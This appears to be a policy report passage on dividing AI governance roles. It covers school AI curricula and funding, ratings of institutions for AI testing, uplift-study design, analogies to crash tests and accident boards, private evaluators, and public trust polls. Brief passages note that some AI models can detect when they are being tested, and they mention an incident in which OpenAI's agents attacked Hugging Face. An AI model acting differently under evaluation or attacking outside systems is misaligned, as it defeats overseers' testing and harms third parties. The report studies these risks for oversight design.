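### Who will teach, who will pay and what will go

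Matt Wrack, who leads the teachers' union NASUWT, welcomed the wider range of subjects but asked who would teach them, how the government would fund them, and how schools would find the time. According to ITPro's *AI to become GCSE subject under national curriculum overhaul*, he called for a costed plan that states how much money schools will receive, when, and for what.

The question about teachers is the most difficult. In 2022/23 only 54.1% of computer science lessons in Years 7 to 13 had a teacher with a relevant qualification above A level, the exam for 18-year-olds, compared with 87.2% of mathematics lessons, according to FE News' *Government incentives failing to tackle loss of subject specialists in schools*. Recruitment has been weak since then. In 2024/25 the government recruited 37% of the trainee computing teachers it wanted, and The Independent's *Government’s potential AI qualification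 ‘may face teacher shortage challenges’* cites a forecast of 79% for the following year. If both years had the same target, the combined shortfall would be 84% of one year's target.

The government replied that acceptances for teacher training in science, technology, engineering and mathematics had risen by 25%. It has also promised to keep funding the National Centre for Computing Education, which trains teachers in digital literacy and AI. This should help specialists in secondary schools more than primary teachers, who usually cover most subjects and will now have to teach citizenship as well. England has more than 200,000 primary teachers, so one day of training for each would cost over £50 million if schools paid £250 for a substitute. Using existing training days would avoid that cost but take time from other subjects.

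The government has been vague about funding. Asked in September 2026 whether schools would get separate funds for the vocational GCSEs, the education secretary, Lucy Powell, said that the government would "work with schools" to make the plans deliverable and that she did not expect every school to offer every subject, according to LBC's *Education Secretary insists new vocational GCSEs are not ‘dumbing down’ system*. Letting schools specialise reduces the cost, but it also means that a pupil's chance to study data and AI will depend on where she lives. The £187 million TechFirst programme, which the government launched in 2025, pays for technology training for young people and workers, but it is not a budget for teaching the new curriculum.

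The government says it will remove unnecessary content so that teachers have time to cover the rest in more depth. Wrack objects that the legal requirements on schools are growing. Laura Trott, the Conservative education spokeswoman, told LBC that core subjects will lose out to citizenship in primary schools (*Pupils will learn about AI, disinformation, and how to ‘disagree agreeably’*).

The computing timetable has little room for new topics. Between 2011/12 and 2024/25, computing's share of teaching time for pupils aged 11 to 14 fell from 4% to 3%. In a 25-hour school week, 3% is 45 minutes, or about 29 hours a year. A module as long as India's, which takes 20 hours, would fill more than two-thirds of that. The government has promised to write the curriculum with the available hours in mind and to test it with teachers. It could answer Wrack's third question by publishing an estimate of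 the hours each new topic needs and a list of what schools can stop teaching.

Adding a subject to the curriculum also does not guarantee that children will be taught it. Financial education entered England's secondary curriculum in 2014, but academies, which are state schools outside local authority control, did not have to follow it, and other schools lacked time and materials. The campaigner Martin Lewis says only one in three pupils remember having such lessons. The government will require academies by law to teach the national curriculum, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *ICT*. Schools will still need the money, training and time that the union asked about.

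## Which institutions suit which role

Each institution described so far has weaknesses, and a government dividing up the work has to decide which weaknesses matter for each role. NIST, for example, publishes its methods but cannot require developers to submit models. The NSA can expect early access to the most powerful models, but it keeps its results secret.

### Seven criteria

- Technical skill: the staff can do the work on current models themselves, or can at least tell when a contractor has done it badly.
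- Access to models: the institution can test new models before release, without the filters that protect the public versions.
- Independence from companies: it can report something that damages a developer without losing money or access.
- Independence from ministers: it can report something that embarrasses the government without losing its director or its budget.
- Readiness to publish: it normally makes its methods, results or teaching materials public.
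- Public reach and trust: it deals directly with many people, and they tend to believe it.
- Staying power: it is likely to have the staff and money for the same work in ten years.

The ratings below are judgements based mainly on the American, British and Canadian cases, and they apply only to work on AI.

| | Technical skill | Access to models | Independence from companies | Independence from ministers | Readiness to publish | Public reach and trust | Staying power |
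|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards laboratory | Strong | Weak | Medium | Medium | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| Testing institute in a ministry | Strong | Strong | Weak | Weak | Medium | Weak | Medium |
| Security agency | Medium | Strong | Strong | Weak | Weak | Medium | Strong |
| Research funder | Medium | Weak | Medium | Medium | Strong | Weak | Medium |
| University or research institute | Strong | Weak | Medium | Strong | Strong | Medium | Medium |
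| School system | Weak | Not needed | Medium | Weak | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Public library | Weak | Not needed | Medium | Medium | Strong | Strong | Medium |

Several of these ratings are open to dispute. Testing institutes get a "strong" for access because few other civilian bodies can test unreleased models with the filters off, although AISI lost some of its access in September 2026. They get a "weak" for independence from companies, even though taxpayers pay their staff, because a developer that dislikes a report can refuse the next test. The "medium" for staying power is a compromise between AISI, which has a budget planned to 2030, and CAISI, which has no basis in law.

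Security agencies know a lot about hacking but have shown no special skill in judging medical advice or bias, so they get only a "medium" for skill. They also depend on developers to submit models voluntarily. However, AI is a small part of their work, and companies need their warnings about foreign attackers, so a quarrel with one developer would do them little harm.

The "strong" rating for universities' independence from ministers holds only for universities with sources of income other than government. Although ministers cannot dismiss professors, they can stop funding research. In April 2025 the Trump administration froze more than $2 billion in grants to Harvard. A judge ruled this unlawful in September, but by then laboratories had gone months without the money.

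Research funders vary most. The National Science Foundation takes little company money and has existed since 1950, whereas the Alignment Project relies partly on AI companies and has run one funding round. Libraries get a "strong" for reach and trust mainly because people trust them. Their reach is weaker, since many adults rarely visit one.

Each role needs only some of the strengths, so adding up the ratings in each row would be misleading. A standards laboratory is well suited to developing measurement methods, which takes skill, openness and patience. Universities are well suited to safety research, provided their funder does not let companies choose the projects. A security agency can defend computer networks without explaining every step in public. Schools and libraries can teach most people, but they need universities or specialist institutes to write and update the material.

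Testing is the difficult case. It takes skill, access and both kinds of independence, and no institution in the table has all four.

### Where the criteria conflict

An institute's access to models conflicts with its independence because developers grant access voluntarily. An institute that has to ask for access to every model will be tempted to soften its reports, even if nobody threatens it. It could reduce the temptation by agreeing in advance on terms that cover several years, including how long each test lasts, which filters the developer switches off and what the institute may publish. A developer could still break the agreement, but it would have to do so openly. The problem doesn't arise with open-weight models, because the institute can test them without the developer's permission.

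Tests that are dangerous to publish create a conflict between secrecy and public learning. Esposito and Zhang's rule of keeping the questions secret and publishing the procedures partly resolves this, but outsiders must still trust that the testers followed the procedures. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) proposes a check for studies of "uplift", which measure how much a model improves people's ability to do harm.

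In such a study, one group attempts a task with ordinary tools such as a search engine, and another group also has the AI model. The model attempts the task alone as well, to show whether the people contribute anything. The task is a harmless substitute for the dangerous one. The uplift is

*U* = (performance with the model) / (performance without it)

If 2% of novices succeed with a search engine and 10% succeed with the model, *U* is 5.

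Vaccaro and colleagues want national institutes such as CAISI and AISI to store the plans for these studies in a secure archive and have independent experts review the methods before the researchers collect data. Approved auditors could later check whether the researchers changed their definition of success after seeing the results. The public could then learn whether a model had passed a test fixed in advance, without learning how to do the task. But the auditors would need to be independent of the institute that holds the archive, especially when that institute ran the study.

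The third conflict arises when one body both promotes AI and judges it. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and Congress voted in 1974 to split it because critics thought it put promotion ahead of safety. Today the British science ministry is responsible for both AISI and the growth of the AI industry, and the US Commerce Department promotes American technology while its testing centre looks for flaws in that technology. Canada's government wants its literacy courses to support wider use of AI.

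Being part of a ministry can give an institute more influence. This is a good reason to keep scientists close to the ministers they privately advise, but a weaker reason to let those ministers decide which test results the public sees. A government could keep the institute in the ministry but give its director a fixed term and the sole right to decide what to publish, apart from details that would help an attacker.

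### Crash tests and accident investigations

Other fields have divided such tasks among several bodies. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety agency, crashes cars with dummies inside to measure what would happen to people. According to the Associated Press, it analyses the data, shares them with the public and sets national safety standards. It buys the cars for its ratings from dealers, so a manufacturer cannot send it a specially prepared one. The agency can also order a recall, which neither AISI nor CAISI can do.

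The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Testers can't buy an unreleased closed model the way they can buy a car from a dealer. A developer can also change a model overnight and make its rating out of date, whereas a car keeps the same frame for years. Finally, some AI models can detect when they are being tested.

The largest difference between safety tests for cars and for AI is the evidence that they predict real harm. Tens of thousands of people die on American roads every year, so researchers can check whether cars with good ratings protect people better in real accidents. AI has caused too few well-documented disasters for a similar check. A government that gave chatbots star ratings for safety would therefore lack the data to show that higher-rated chatbots are safer.

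Accident investigation is a closer model for some AI incidents. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aircraft accidents and serious accidents on railways, roads and water. It does not make rules or impose fines, and claimants cannot use its conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages. This gives companies less reason to hide mistakes from it. Manufacturers and airlines provide engineers who help establish the facts, but the board alone determines the probable cause and publishes it.

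The NTSB began inside the Department of Transportation. Congress made it fully independent, starting in 1975, because its investigators may have to criticise the department. Its independence still has limits. The president appoints its five members, and in May 2025 President Trump dismissed the vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, before his term ended.

AI has no equivalent board. After the incidents of July 2026, OpenAI had outside organisations examine its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and AISI investigated itself before planning an outside review. These investigations produced useful reports, but in each case the organisation responsible could influence who investigated it and what the investigators saw. A permanent board could choose its own investigators and compare incidents across developers.

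A board that investigates AI incidents would have more trouble getting evidence than the NTSB does. Airliners must carry recorders built to survive a crash, and crashes are hard to conceal. The records of what an AI agent did usually belong to the developer, which may delete them before anyone notices the harm. The board would therefore achieve little unless developers had to keep these records and hand them over.

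Aviation also has a separate system for near misses. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA. The aviation regulator pays for the system but does not run it, because pilots were reluctant to confess to a body that could suspend their licences. AI engineers might also be reluctant to report a failed safeguard to a ministry that buys or regulates their employer's products. A university or standards laboratory would be a better place to send such reports.

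### Private evaluators and developers

The strongest argument for leaving tests to developers is that they know their models best. They can test a model during training, when it is easiest to change, without waiting for another organisation to recruit experts or secure a computer system. OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks found mistakes that other evaluators had missed, which shows that a company's own research can be useful outside the company.

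Independent private evaluators add an outside view. They can pay higher salaries than a ministry, and a president cannot stop them from publishing. Several evaluators can also check one another's work and catch mistakes that may go unnoticed at a single national institute.

Car safety provides good evidence for this view. American insurers, who pay for the damage after crashes, fund a private laboratory, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. In 2012 it introduced a test in which only the front corner of a car hits a barrier, a type of crash that the government's ratings did not cover. Only three of the first 11 cars earned a good or acceptable rating, and manufacturers redesigned many models afterwards. Insurers gain when cars are safer, so their money did not corrupt the test.

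In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working for a non-profit organisation, reported that two Volkswagen diesel cars released far more nitrogen oxides on the road than the law allowed. The regulator had missed this because the cars' software recognised the official laboratory tests and reduced emissions during them. But Volkswagen admitted the deception only in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its next diesel models.

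But these testers did not need the manufacturer's permission, and AI evaluators often need the developer's. A developer can limit them to a few days of testing, keep the filters on, forbid publication or end the contract. If an evaluator has five clients that each pay $4 million a year, one damaging report could cost it 20% of its income, and more if other clients also left. Even an honest evaluator might respond to this pressure by dropping tests that clients dislike.

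Developers' own studies also vary in quality. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed studies of harmful uplift, including ones by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and found small samples, missing control groups and methods too different to compare. They recommend that studies have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern. If the success rates are 2% and 10%, as in the example above, this requires about 220 people in each group. A developer that wants to launch next month has little reason to spend the time and money needed to recruit 440 people for a test of one model.

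Public institutes face the same risk of losing access, as AISI did when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without AISI's tests. But a public institute can still pay its staff after a developer refuses access, and a government can make testing a condition of buying the model.

Who pays an evaluator therefore matters more than whether it is public or private. A public body could choose private evaluators, pay them from a common fund and rotate them among developers. No developer could then dismiss an evaluator for an unwelcome finding, although ministers might try to influence which evaluators are chosen. This arrangement would also keep the private sector's advantages of competition and higher pay.

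The US government has so far relied on voluntary promises. In September 2026, President Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a safety pact. The Associated Press reported in November that his administration had not said how it would monitor whether they did this. OpenAI had meanwhile asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, so at least one developer sees a use for a public tester.

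### Whom the public trusts

A test result does more good if people believe it. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report that 72% of Americans in a 2025 Gallup survey wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety before release, compared with 48% for the government and 37% for each company. The percentages add up to more than 100, so many people evidently wanted more than one tester.

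*Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (Verasight, 2026) reports a June survey in which 1,690 US adults were asked whom they "trust more to determine whether the model is safe". The government got 30% and Anthropic 14%, while 56% did not know enough to answer. The question was about one model because Anthropic and the government were in a dispute over it at the time, according to *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (Verasight, 2026). The result is therefore weak evidence that people trust the government more than companies in general. In the same survey, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment.

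The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in the same month (*AI Toplines*, 2026). Of these, 62% preferred that the government set standards and check whether companies meet them, and 24% preferred that companies do both. In a separate question, which followed a short argument for each side, 59% favoured government tests before release and 23% opposed them. The question mentioned bioweapons and nuclear attacks, which may have increased support.

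Despite this support, two-thirds of the 2,064 US adults surveyed by CBS News (2026) and YouGov in May 2026 thought that government policy would certainly or probably not make sure that people use AI appropriately. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) surveyed 2,051 adults and found that people want companies and the government to manage AI together.

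Partnerships also did well in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), which asked 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025 whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above", but more than half of those who chose some form of management picked either a multinational or a public-private partnership. The question was about running AI systems, though, and people may want an AI tester to be more independent of companies than a partner would be.

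Scientific bodies also rank highly. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that Americans prefer international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations to technology companies for making decisions about its development. However, people may disagree about how independent "independent experts" are. In October 2025 the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults and found that Democrats and Republicans differ in how far they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. A testing body with advisers from only one political camp could lose the other camp's trust even if its tests were sound.

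There is less evidence about whom people would trust to teach them about AI. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) surveyed 3,152 US adults in June 2026 and found that more than twice as many had asked an AI system for help with AI as had asked another person. This probably reflects convenience, since trust in AI remained low. Schools and libraries therefore compete with AI systems as sources of information about AI. They could build on people's habit of asking AI by having learners ask a chatbot about its weaknesses and then check the answer against an independent source.

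All these surveys come from the United States, where some of the institutions have been involved in political disputes. British or Canadian answers might differ.

### Which roles countries fill

World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) compares 24 countries on 22 indicators. The table shows how many have what the review calls "relatively stable arrangements" for some of the roles discussed here:

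| Role | Countries out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Monitoring signs of risk | 16 |
| Taking part in international work on standards and tests | 14 |
| Safety research and risk assessment | 11 |
| Testing and auditing AI systems, including attempts to break safeguards | about 9 |
| Public participation and AI literacy | about 9 |
| Sharing information across borders and holding joint exercises | 7 |
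| Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 |
| Controlling how developers deploy AI systems | 5 |

More countries fill roles that involve documents and committees than roles that involve daily operations. One likely reason is cost, since joining a standards committee takes a few experts, while an incident-reporting centre needs staff on call all year.

The scores measure whether arrangements exist and give little indication of how well they work. The researchers answered 130 yes-or-no factual questions, then used the answers to place each country in one of five tiers, from S (the highest) to D, on each indicator. For safety research, a country reaches tier S if it has a national research body or programme, dedicated funding, an official method of assessing risk, and a government report on AI safety or risk since 2024. Budget size makes no difference, so CAISI and AISI count equally as national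 institutes. The table counts countries in tiers S and A.

A "no" means only that the researchers found no public evidence by the end of August 2026, so secret work by a security agency does not count. General rules on cyber security or data protection count only if they mention AI, so a country with a good general system for reporting cyberattacks could still score low on incidents. European Union laws count separately for France, Germany and Italy, which makes one set of laws look like three national efforts. The indicator for AI literacy also includes public consultations and complaints channels, so it cannot show how many countries teach their citizens about AI.

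The review's origin is also a reason for some caution. The World Internet Conference is based in Beijing, the writing group comes mainly from Chinese institutions, the contributors include Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, and China is one of the countries assessed. However, a University of Cambridge researcher co-led the project, and the conference published its criteria and avoided overall scores and rankings, which leaves less room for favouritism. The sample is also uneven, with 13 high-income countries and only three lower-middle- or low-income ones (Egypt, Ethiopia and India).

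The gap in incident reporting is still too large to dismiss as a result of the scoring method, and it is consistent with the lack of an accident board. Smaller countries could help to fill this gap. A country without a leading AI developer has little chance of testing the newest models before release, but incidents happen wherever people use AI. Such a country could set up a confidential reporting system, investigate serious cases and share its findings with countries that have better access to the models.
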